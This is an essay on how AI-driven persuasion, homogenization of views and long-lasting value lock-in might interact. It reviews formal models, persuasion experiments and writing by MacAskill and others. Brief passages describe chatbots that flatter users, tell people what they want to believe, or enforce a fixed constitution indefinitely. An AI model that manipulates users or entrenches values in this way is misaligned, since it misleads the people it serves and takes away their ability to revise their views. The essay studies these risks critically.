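The millers' leader will overturn a majority he dislikes if doing so costs him no more than H, which is the case when support is within Δ of one half. If support is in that range, the farmers' leader gets nothing next year, whatever the harvest. She therefore has four options worth considering: leave opinion alone, move it to an even split, or push it just out of his reach, to ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ. Kunievsky calls the last two positions "semi-locks".

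A semi-lock secures only one policy. If she locks in support for an open border and there is a glut next year, she will want the border closed, but the millers' leader will happily leave it open. With even odds of a glut, a semi-lock is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to her.

The table uses the same invented numbers for both versions of the model. Support for an open border starts at 70 percent in every case. Brackets show the total value of the leader's best choice.

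| k | Δ | Majority out of the rival's reach | Leader without a rival, opposed by the majority | Leader who hands over to a rival, backed by the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 60% or more | Leaves opinion alone (0.45) | Leaves opinion alone, already safe (1.45) |
| 10 | 0.32 | About 82% or more | Moves it to 50% (1.50) | Moves it to about 82% (1.31) |
| 1 | 1.00 | None | Moves it to 50% (1.86) | Leaves opinion alone, can't be made safe (1.00) |

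At k = 10, raising support from 70 to about 82 percent lowers the leader's payoff by 0.135 and adds 0.45, leaving her with 1 − 0.135 + 0.45, or about 1.31. If she left opinion alone, her rival would overturn the majority and she would have only the 1 she gained this year. But if support started at 60 percent, locking in the majority would lower her payoff by 0.47 and add only 0.45, so she would leave opinion alone.

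At k = 1, no majority is safe. The safest position is unanimity, and moving a unanimous public to an even split costs k × 0.5², or k/4. The rival will do this if k/4 is less than H, so with this cost function no majority can be locked in when k is below 4H.

Falling costs can thus push a leader in opposite directions. As k drops from 100 to 10, the majority she needs to unite to be safe grows from 60 to 82 percent of the public, and at k = 5 it is about 95 percent. Below k = 4, she can't make any majority safe and has no reason to try.

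Kunievsky has no general proof for rivals with a long future, so he solved that version numerically over 600 periods. When persuasion was expensive, neither leader acted across wide ranges of public opinion, and large majorities survived. When it was cheap, opinion converged on an even split. Each leader then gets their preferred policy while in office without paying for persuasion, and the border opens and closes with changes of government as well as with the harvest.

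### Why a lasting majority needs an advantage

If rivals have equally good persuasion tools, better tools make a majority less secure. This is a problem for a simple version of the lock-in argument, in which better tools let whoever is in charge fix public opinion permanently in place. Hackenburg and colleagues describe politics as a contest in which power goes to whoever can out-persuade their rivals. In such a contest, a leader's advantage over the other side matters more than how persuasive the tools are in general.

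Kunievsky assumes equal costs. If persuasion instead costs the farmers' leader k = 1 and the millers' leader k = 10, a majority on her side is safe from him at about 82 percent. That threshold depends on his costs, but she can build the majority at her own lower cost. Even if only 30 percent of the public supports an open border at the start, she can raise support to 82 percent for 0.27 and gain more than she spends. He can't build a majority that is safe from her, because she can overturn one of any size. This fits Kokotajlo's expectation that a few large ideologies would win because they would have better tools than everyone else.

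A majority could also last if persuasion made people's new views hard to change. Suppose both leaders begin with k = 1, but the farmers' leader teaches her new supporters to distrust anything the millers say. If persuading them then costs the millers' leader ten times as much, she again has a safe majority at 82 percent, even though her technology is no better than his.

In Kunievsky's model, tools that change beliefs lower k and tools that fix beliefs in place raise it, so they have opposite effects, although the argument's first premise treats them as two versions of one danger. Lock-in becomes more likely if the fixing tools improve faster, or if one side can use the changing tools first and the fixing tools right after.

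### What persuasion costs now

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading an American voter. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition about equally. Support initially rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

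They then tried to get people to talk to the chatbot outside a survey. About $200 of advertising on Meta produced 55 conversations. If each conversation had the same lasting effect as in the experiment, the cost was about $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to chat reduced the cost to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48. The researchers estimated that video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter.

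The chatbot's advantage depends heavily on how much of the video's measured effect is assumed to persist in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked experts to estimate this share, and the median answer was 14 percent. They used the lowest answer, 1 percent, for the video but did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, persuading a voter by video would cost about $7, much less than with the chatbot.

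Scale was a bigger problem than price. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the paid version of their advertisement to 130 million adults would win about 57,000 votes, roughly one per 2,300 viewers. The survey company had only about 110,000 active American users, who would yield 5,500 votes. This supports Kunievsky's assumption that costs rise faster than the size of the shift, since a campaign soon runs out of people willing to talk. It also suggests that k is still very high for anyone who wants to shift opinion across a whole country.

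Those chatbots were early ones. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment, begun in August 2025, in which every AI model tested changed views on immigration more than the human persuasion did. Campaigns may also find more people to talk to, because they already send billions of text messages each American election cycle and some of their platforms allow two-way conversations. But *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news and that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale, even when AI use is widespread.

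### An even split is not a hardened one

Kunievsky uses "polarized" to mean only that opinion is evenly split, and his result depends on views being easy to change. In one country, half the people might favour an open border, and most of them would switch after a good television programme. In another, half might be Catholic and half Protestant, with hardly any conversions in a century. Both countries are split 50–50, but only the first kind of split would help a leader who wants to swing the majority next year.

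A leader of this kind has no reason to want the closed groups that Barnes and Clarke feared, because hardened factions would raise k and make her insurance worthless. The model therefore only weakly supports the claim that cheap persuasion leads to fragmentation, even though it predicts what Kunievsky calls polarization.

### Voters who notice

The model treats the public as a single number that moves when someone pays to move it. Real voters may notice that a leader is trying to persuade them, and a rival can point it out. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a warning in an experiment on economic misconceptions with 2,144 Americans. Before ChatGPT argued with them, some participants read that its training data favoured the other party's sources and saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. The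 warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent. Participants who saw it wrote more and argued more, and 22 percent completely reversed their view, compared with 34 percent of those who saw no warning.

A warning like this could raise a rival's costs. If the same spending produces a shift 28 percent smaller, k rises by a factor of about 1.9 (1/0.72²). In the example above, k would rise from 3, at which no majority is safe, to about 5.8, at which a majority of 92 percent is safe. A party could therefore protect its majority by discrediting the other side's AI, without improving its own. If both parties did this, persuasion would become more expensive for everyone.

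Heavy use of persuasion might also make people listen less carefully, or more sceptically. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) points out that participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments knew they were in a scientific study, which may have made the chatbot seem more neutral than a campaign's would. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI adviser with an incentive to tell people what they would like to believe. People who understand this incentive can discount the predictable slant, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. People who underestimate it mistake the slant for information. The model has no leader trying to win a majority, but it suggests that the cost of persuasion should depend on what voters expect from the source. Kunievsky's cost function leaves out these expectations.

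In his model, opinion also stays where a leader moves it, but in the experiments most of the shift fades, usually within months. Suppose only a third of the shift lasted until the rival's turn. A leader with 70 percent support who wanted to have 82 percent by then would first have to raise support by about 35 points, to more than 100 percent, which is impossible. Fading alone would therefore prevent the lock, unless she could keep repeating the message.

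### Leaders who compete at the same time

In Kunievsky's model, rival leaders alternate in power on a fixed schedule, and whoever is out of office can't persuade anyone. Actual leaders don't know whether they will lose power, so their best choice depends on how likely they think a handover is. With the numbers used above, at k = 10 and with 70 percent of the public behind her, the farmers' leader prefers the safe majority of 82 percent only if she thinks the chance of a handover is above about 58 percent. If she thinks it is lower, she does better to keep the public easy to swing. Her own persuasion might also change that chance by affecting who wins the election.

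In ordinary politics, opposition parties campaign at the same time as the government. *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025) comes closer to this by modeling persuasion as a game in which many actors compete at once for influence over a social network. Hearing both sides together may make people harder to persuade. In a study of 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that 59 percent changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 percent after talking to a balanced one. If this holds for campaigns, a government with an active opposition would find it harder to build a safe majority or to overturn an old one.

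The restriction to two policies matters too, because it rules out compromise. A border can be open to wheat and closed to barley, or open with a tariff, and rivals who could settle on a tariff might stop spending money to reverse each other's policies. Kunievsky also assumes that leaders respond only to current opinion and the current state of the world, so they can't promise to leave a majority alone as long as the other side does the same.

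### Leaders who always want the same thing

No published study appears to have tested whether leaders behave as the model predicts. Historically, rulers without legal rivals have rarely aimed for the even split it predicts. Soviet elections regularly reported over 99 percent support for the official candidates, and the Nazis used radio to spread a single outlook. Such rulers may have feared a coup or an uprising, which would make their position more like that of a leader with a rival. They also needed people to work, fight and inform on their neighbours, which takes more than the support of a bare majority.

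Many of them also wanted the same things every year. A leader without a rival aims for an even split only because she may need the opposite policy later, so a movement committed to one creed has no reason to aim for one. If it faces a rival, it also has more reason to build a safe majority. Suppose the farmers' leader knew she would want the border open next year as well. A safe majority would then be worth 0.9 to her instead of 0.45, and at k = 10 she would build one even from 60 percent support. But below k = 4 her certainty would make no difference, because a rival with equally cheap persuasion could still overturn any majority she built.

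## Homogenization: whether shared AI systems make values alike

Homogenization can happen even if no leader is trying to persuade anyone. If most people take advice from the same few AI systems, they might all drift towards whatever outlook those systems express.

Discussions of homogenization often fail to distinguish four kinds of similarity. Suppose a thousand people each ask an AI assistant to help write a eulogy for a parent. The assistants may make similar suggestions. The eulogies may then read alike, even though the mourners felt very differently about their parents. The mourners may also come to share opinions, such as that the state should pay for hospice care, and values, such as how much weight to give caring for a dying parent when it conflicts with a career.

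Any of these can happen without the next. People can ignore a suggestion, or use a suggested phrase without believing it. They can also share an opinion for different reasons. An angler and a Buddhist monk might both oppose a dam that would kill fish, the angler because he wants to catch them and the monk because he thinks no one should kill them. The lock-in argument depends on people's values becoming alike, but most of the evidence is about what AI systems write.

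### Similar answers from different AI systems

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and tested more than 70 language models on 100 of them. They measured how similar pairs of answers were in meaning by using software to convert each answer into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with identical answers scoring 1. Each model answered each request 50 times, and in 79 percent of cases the average similarity among those answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers were that time is a river, and a smaller group were that it is a weaver.

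Whether a score of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues noted that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but cautioned that this was not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they would score well above 0.2 even if people had written them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes this objection and points out that a metaphor about a river and one about a thief can score above 0.8. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, reports that under that paper's stricter test, 20 to 32 percent of pairs of genuinely different answers passed the threshold, although some of the original effect survived.

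Parikh avoided the problem by asking for single words, which either match or don't. He put 96 short requests to 105 models, eight times each. When he asked them to name a tree, 95 percent of the answers were "oak". When he asked for any word at all, 46 percent were "serendipity". He had records of people's answers for 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. This is good evidence that AI systems resemble one another more than people do, but naming a tree doesn't express a value.

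Arguments about public questions are more relevant. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares human writers' answers with those of five leading models on 195 debate questions, each of which the *New York Times* had put to several writers. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 percent. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. Other writers discussed religious purification, or how ideas of hygiene differ between societies.

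Asking for variety helped, but a typical model told to make its essays differ as widely as possible still found only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made. The five models together found 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8 percent of those that only one person had made. Arguments that only one person makes are therefore the most likely to be lost if people leave the thinking to AI.

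An editor who commissions a debate looks for people who disagree, so these writers were probably more varied than a random group of readers. The study gives strong evidence that AI would be a poor replacement for an opinion page, but weaker evidence that it narrows the range of arguments ordinary people would otherwise think of.

### From AI answers to people's writing

Some of this similarity passes into people's own work. Parikh cites an experiment in which writers who had help from GPT-4 wrote stories that were better but more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models mathematically how this might develop over time. In one version, each writer gradually settles on a mixture of their preferred style and that of the AI they use.

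Suppose Amara prefers to make 70 percent of her sentences long, and Bo prefers 20 percent. They share an AI system, 40 percent of whose sentences are long, and both give its style a weight of 0.8 and their own preference a weight of 0.2. Amara will settle at 46 percent (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40) and Bo at 36 percent, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to 10.

Now suppose the AI's developers keep retraining it on what Amara and Bo write. The AI ends up at 45 percent, Amara at 50 and Bo at 40, so the gap between them is still 10 points. Retraining has changed the style they converge on, but they converge because they both follow the same AI. If each had a personal AI that learned only from its user, Amara would return to 70 percent and Bo to 20.

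Thejaswi and colleagues also show why people might conform too much. A writer who adopts the common style benefits from being easier to read, but other people share the loss when a distinctive voice disappears. The researchers note that their model concerns style and not reasoning. People who write alike can still want different things, as lawyers on opposite sides of a case do.

### How users and an AI could mislead each other

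A better-known model, from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), deals with the beliefs of a group of people who learn from an AI that is also learning from them. Suppose the users are doctors who want to know what percentage of patients a new drug helps. In each round, every doctor treats some patients, which gives her a noisy but unbiased measurement. Her private estimate is the average of her own measurements. She combines it with the AI's latest answer and tells the AI this combined belief.

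The doctors mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source. If Dr Nwosu tells it that the drug helps 60 percent of patients, its next answer will partly repeat her view. She takes this as confirmation and becomes more confident, and the AI then treats her extra confidence as new evidence. They have both counted the same patients twice, and they will do so again in the next round.

The model has N participants: one AI and N − 1 users, who don't talk to one another. Each participant reports their confidence, which here means how much evidence they think they have. The weight λ₁ is the share of each user's reported confidence that the AI accepts, and λ₂ is the share of the AI's reported confidence that each user accepts. For example, a weight of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of the reported evidence.

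Qiu and colleagues put these weights in a trust matrix, a table with a row and a column for each participant. The AI's row contains λ₁ for every user, each user's row contains λ₂ for the AI, and every other entry is zero. Suppose each user's confidence includes one extra unit of double-counted evidence. The AI accepts λ₁ from each of the N − 1 users, for a total of (N − 1)λ₁. Each user then accepts λ₂ of that total, so one trip around the loop turns one unit into (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units.

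The double-counted evidence grows with every trip if that number is above 1, while each repetition is weaker than the last if it is below 1. The trip takes two rounds, so the growth factor per round is the square root, √((N − 1)λ₁λ₂), which is the spectral radius of the trust matrix.

According to the theorem, the probability that every participant's combined belief will approach the truth is 1 if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and 0 if it is greater than 1. The printed theorem uses the symbol for private estimates instead of combined beliefs. This must be a slip, because the proof deals with combined beliefs, and a private estimate is a plain average of honest measurements, which always approaches the truth.

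With 100 users and one AI (N = 101), a small change in trust makes the difference:

| λ₁ and λ₂ | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | How reported confidence grows in the long run | Where combined beliefs end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | In proportion to the number of rounds | At the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | Roughly with the square of the number of rounds | At the truth, with too much confidence |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | By about 21 percent every two rounds | At a false value |

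In the last case, new measurements arrive at a steady rate while the double-counted evidence compounds, so the earliest measurements eventually dominate. The model's equations imply that the first ten rounds eventually supply about 61 percent of what everyone believes. Everything the doctors learn after round 50 supplies less than 1 percent, however long they continue. This is both homogenization and entrenchment, since everyone holds the same belief and new evidence hardly changes it.

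However, a "false value" may be very close to the truth. With weights of 0.11, the final belief draws on many early measurements from 100 people, and most of their errors cancel out. If only the users take measurements, the typical error in the final belief is about 2 percent of the error in a single measurement. If one doctor's measurement is usually off by 10 percentage points, the group will settle about 0.2 points from the right answer. This still meets the theorem's definition of lock-in, although the error would be too small for patients to notice.

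The loop is more dangerous when the early measurements share a flaw. Suppose the first patients were all young, and the drug works much less well in older people. Ordinary averaging would correct the mistake as older patients came in. Above the threshold, the doctors would never fully correct it, and they would become steadily more certain of the wrong number.

This can happen even if some users trust the AI more than others. An extension of the theorem lets trust vary between people and change slowly over time, and replaces the product with a sum over all users. Suppose the AI gives each of 100 users a weight of 0.1, while 90 sceptical users give the AI a weight of 0.05 and 10 devoted users give it 0.6. The total is 90 × 0.1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.05, which is above the threshold. The sceptics also end up with the false belief, which they would have avoided without the devoted users.

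### Whether real AI systems form such a loop

Qiu and colleagues argue that an AI with a hundred million users would not necessarily cause lock-in, even though N − 1 appears in the threshold, because people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. They point out that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gave an entire crowd only the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if users gave the AI's reported confidence more than full weight.

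AI systems also learn from sources other than their users, such as experiments, old books and the results of running computer programs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how it interacts with the loop. In their equations, giving the AI its own measurements isn't enough, because those also arrive at a steady rate while the double-counted evidence compounds. But if better sources led developers to rely less on users' opinions, λ₁ would fall, which could bring the system below the threshold. Users who checked the AI's claims could have the same effect by lowering λ₂.

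The more basic objection is that the theorem is about questions that have a true answer. A drug helps a definite percentage of patients, and honest measurements cluster around that number. It is much less clear what would count as an honest measurement of how much people owe their parents. Someone who believes in moral truth might treat experiences and intuitions as noisy measurements of it. Someone who doesn't can still worry that people who hear their own opinions repeated will become too sure of them, but the theorem gives no precise result for that case.

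Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization wouldn't help, because it would only replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. Their formula allows these small echo chambers but sets a higher threshold for them. With one user and one AI, N = 2 and the threshold is λ₁λ₂ = 1, so at least one of them must give the other's reports more than full weight. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 were enough. The higher threshold is only partly reassuring, because a personal AI might give its only user a great deal of weight. Different users would also settle on different beliefs, so the result would be entrenchment without homogenization. This is compatible with Thejaswi and colleagues' finding that personalization can preserve differences in style.

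### A simulation and a year of conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The model also played an "authority" that could see the group's opinions and advised each person. The four topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump was first elected, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier.

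On every topic, the simulated people converged on a position near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps, averaging about 0.5, and gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The pattern held across eight runs.

The mathematical model instead implies that a group should settle near the average of its early evidence, which for Ginsburg would be close to the middle. The instructions may explain the difference. The researchers told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and required them to take an unambiguous stance in under ten words without calling the issue complex. They also told the authority to choose one of the existing opinions instead of blending them. Real people who had to answer this way might also end up at an extreme. The simulated people received no new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether evidence would have changed their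 minds. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include it.

For real-world evidence, they analysed WildChat, 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models on a public website over a year. They used AI to extract the concepts in each message and arranged these in a tree, with general ideas near the top. Concepts that meet only near the top, as "baptism" and "tariffs" might, are unrelated, and messages full of such pairs count as diverse. The researchers focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely connected to morality, politics or religion.

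They reasoned that if the loop exists, users' messages should become less diverse over time, and the decline should speed up whenever a new model version arrives, because each version has learned from more recent human data. Support for the first prediction was mixed. The diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The second prediction had stronger support. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data. But for one of these changes, most of the alternative measures showed no clear effect, and one pointed upwards.

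The researchers then followed the most active 1 percent of users to check that the results didn't simply reflect different people arriving. All six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not one of them. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity fell.

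I think the larger problem is that the measured concepts show what people wrote about, which may have little to do with what they believed. If a thousand users asked about abortion, half to defend it and half to condemn it, their messages would look homogeneous, whereas if they shared one religion and asked about everything from divorce to war, their messages would look diverse. So even a clear fall in this measure would not show that people's values had become more alike.

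### A shift in values that faded

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a September 2026 experiment that measured values directly. Each of 200 American adults advised people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. For the second dilemma only, three groups of 50 first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a fourth group read a fixed text the researchers put together from the three systems' answers. The AI systems were told not to recommend a decision, and their instructions named no values.

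All three conversation groups moved towards what psychologists call personal focus (values such as achievement and independence) and away from social focus (values such as tradition and concern for others). The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale relative to the comparison group, which read the text. Most of it came from participants giving more importance to success and status, and their concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference from the comparison group was close to zero.

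The researchers found no sign that people's value rankings had become more alike. Just after the conversations, the rankings were if anything slightly more varied. People can all move in the same direction without getting closer together. If Mei starts at −1 and Omar at +1, and both move up by 0.4, they are still 2 points apart. By the last dilemma, people who had talked to an AI differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others, but there was no detectable reduction in how much they differed over which values they put first. Their written advice didn't converge, although each person's advice echoed the words and ideas of their own conversation.

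The conversation groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma, so the extra time to think may have contributed to the shift. With 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small change in variety. It lasted about half an hour, so it can't show what happens to someone who asks an assistant about every difficult decision for years. If each shift fades within minutes, that person's values may never change much, but she would still make each decision while the shift was at its strongest.

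There is some evidence that AI systems themselves lean in the same direction. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between two options in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. All three tended to put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection. People who talk to such models could plausibly pick up some of this emphasis, but the study did not test users.

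### The case for convergence

Some people hope that AI will bring opinions closer together. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that language models could undo much of the damage done by social media, according to the news site Hvylya. In his view, social media rewarded divisive content and let populist ideas bypass the experts and editors who used to keep them out. AI companies, by contrast, build their products to give accurate, balanced answers that agree with experts.

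The journalist John Burn-Murdoch analysed tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society and found that all the widely used chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate views that experts share. Even Grok, on average, steered conversations towards the centre-right rather than the far right. UnHerd objected that he had relied on simulated users, an unproven method, and had ignored sycophancy.

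Experiments with real people partly support Williams's conclusion. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults chat with a bot about a divisive topic, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine, or about something non-political. People whose bot argued against their views ended up less extreme than those who had the non-political chat. But the researchers had told the bot to disagree, and most people don't give their assistant that instruction. Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary AI advice brought people's decisions closer together, which is better evidence for Williams, although those decisions were mostly about money. Rathje and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot had no clear effect on how extreme people's views on gun control were.

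Companies' incentives may also change. William Brady and Eli Finkel argue in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that if AI products are free and depend on advertising, companies will profit by capturing attention, as social media companies did. There are already signs that chatbots rarely unsettle their users. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which social media was nearly three times as likely as AI conversations to make people doubt their beliefs. Yet 77 percent wanted AI to do better at offering other viewpoints and corrections. The survey relies on people's own reports, and a person can become better informed without noticing any doubt.

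Moving people towards experts is also different from moving them towards the centre. Vaccine experts don't hold a position halfway between doctors and conspiracy theorists. On moral questions, the centre can be wrong. In 1788, a moderate member of the British Parliament might have voted to limit how many enslaved people a ship could carry, while the members who wanted to abolish the trade looked extreme. An assistant that nudged everyone towards moderate views would have helped calm the debate and might have delayed abolition.

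### Learning and copying

An AI can make people's opinions more alike by teaching them something or by giving them an opinion to copy, and the fall in variety could be the same in both cases. A thousand people might all learn from an AI that antibiotics don't cure colds. The same people would be copying an opinion if they came to prefer one candidate because the AI described her more warmly.

To tell learning from copying, researchers could change what the AI says while leaving the evidence the same. People who are learning should notice at least some of the AI's mistakes, while people who are copying will follow it either way. The existing evidence is mixed. Conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories much less when the AI couldn't use facts, which suggests that believers were responding to reasons. But in the contest between AI and elite debaters, inaccurate claims were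 associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

Copying an AI often makes sense for an individual, but it can make the majority less accurate. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority of them will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all copy an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, each person does much better, but the majority is right only 90 percent of the time, because everyone is wrong whenever the AI is. Real people's errors are far from independent, since they already read the same newspapers and listen to the same friends, so the actual loss would be smaller, and copying could even make the majority more accurate.

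The United States has already been through a period like this. On a typical evening in the 1960s, roughly 90 percent of television viewers watched a newscast from one of three networks, all of which relied heavily on officials and recognized experts. Americans agreed about basic facts much more than they do now. But when the government reported a second attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, which probably never happened, few of them had another source to check the report against.

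Learning is harder to define for values. Suppose a woman talks to an AI about a job offer and realizes that her partner's illness matters more to her than she had admitted. She has learned something about what she values, and could explain it to a friend. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people discussing three different dilemmas with three different AI systems all came to care a little more about success, but this effect had faded by the next task. That looks more like absorbing an emphasis than learning, although a lesson about one dilemma might not apply to another.

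Williams's argument works best if experts form their views independently of AI. An assistant that learned from independent experts would weaken the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, because its answers would depend less on what its users already thought. But Qiu and colleagues point out that scientists may use language models both to write papers and to review them. If developers then train new models on those papers, the experts become the users in the loop. Developers would probably give an expert's paper more weight than an ordinary user's opinion. If 100 experts each got a weight of 0.5, the system would pass the threshold once each expert gave the AI a weight above 0.02.

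## Value lock-in: how a temporary state could become permanent

Hardened, divided or uniform beliefs would affect the distant future only if something kept them in place. Premise 4 is that such a state lasts until someone builds advanced AI, and premise 5 is that the values held at that time then become very hard to change. The state might need to last only ten or twenty years for premise 4 to hold, but premise 5 is about values lasting thousands or even millions of years, far longer than any human arrangement has lasted.

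### What the term means

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but may later cool and set. He defines "value lock-in" as an event that makes one value system, or a set of them, persist for an extremely long time. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that his case rests on contentious claims, including that society is fairly plastic now and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

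In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but can't escape a terrible form with little or no value. This danger is narrower than value lock-in, which doesn't have to be terrible. A world that permanently rejected torture would have locked in a value, and few people would call it a dystopia. Persuasion tools have more to do with dystopias in which most people like things as they are than with those that depend on force.

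MacAskill returned to the subject in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he admits that "lock-in" is awkward to define. Defining it as a state that nobody can leave excludes the case of a ruling council that could repeal its founding law at any time but never does. The term could instead mean a state that is very likely to persist, but that may exclude a society that alternates forever between boom and bust, because that society keeps changing.

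He prefers the definition in "AGI and Lock-in", a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under it, global value lock-in happens at a particular time if many different values could have ended up guiding powerful actors before then, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Suppose that in 2030 any of twenty moral outlooks could still come to guide the world's governments, and that by 2040 only three could. That would be lock-in even if nobody knew which of the three would win. Lock-in is also a matter of degree, since the definition doesn't specify how much smaller the set has to be.

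### How a divided world could stay divided

The smaller set can contain one outlook or several. A single creed could become permanent, which is the more familiar picture, or several groups could each keep their own values forever, in fixed proportions.

Countries might lock in their differences by agreement. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, and inspect each other's systems to check that they do. If a northern and a southern bloc agreed that neither would preach to the other's citizens, the AI systems would still enforce the treaty two hundred years later, even if most southerners by then wanted to hear what northerners think.

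Borders could have the same effect without an agreement. If defending territory is much easier than taking it, even a weak group can keep what it has. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until someone invented a way past them. According to Forethought, the advantage could become permanent if defenders still had it when almost nothing was left to invent.

Barnes was worried about "uncoordinated expansion", in which groups spread out before they have thought together about what to do. MacAskill considers this in space, where he estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours. If star systems are easy to defend and belong to whoever arrives first, then three blocs with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the world's launch capacity might still control roughly those shares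 of the galaxy a million years later. Auctioning the star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time. Later trade could change the shares, but each bloc would be trading with what it got at the start.

These routes require different amounts of trust. A treaty works only if both sides trust the same inspectors, which very fragmented societies might not. Defended borders and a race for territory require no trust, so they are the more likely result of severe fragmentation.

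### Why persuasion alone would probably not last

Even with excellent persuasion tools, a creed loses a few people in each generation. If it retained 99 percent of each generation and gained no converts, half of its members' descendants would still hold it after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years. That would be more than enough for premise 4. But after 10,000 years fewer than 2 percent would still hold it, which falls far short of premise 5.

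Rivals can also win people back, and in Kunievsky's model a rival with cheap enough persuasion tools could overturn any majority. Events can undo persuasion as well. The Soviet Communist Party controlled schools and newspapers for about seventy years, but it lost power within a few years once the economy was failing and its leaders began allowing open criticism.

According to Forethought's essay, past regimes didn't last because rulers died, couldn't choose the next generation's values, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably pursue their goals after they were gone. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove all of these limits.

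### What advanced AI would add

Drawing on "AGI and Lock-in", MacAskill describes how a government that dominates the world could keep a constitution forever. It would first train an AI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. It would then give that AI control of the police and army, or build every police and military system to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building systems that don't. It would also store copies of the AI in several places. Since the working systems learn and may change, it would periodically reload the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court has to interpret the Constitution.

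Copying software can pass on values much more accurately than bringing up children can. Suppose a system stores several copies of a record of its values, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, independently of the others. Once a year, the system compares the copies and repairs any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the chance that two or more are corrupted in the same year is about three in a million, so the record would probably fail within a million years. With nine copies, the chance that at least five are corrupted in the same year is about one in eight trillion, so the record would almost certainly last that long.

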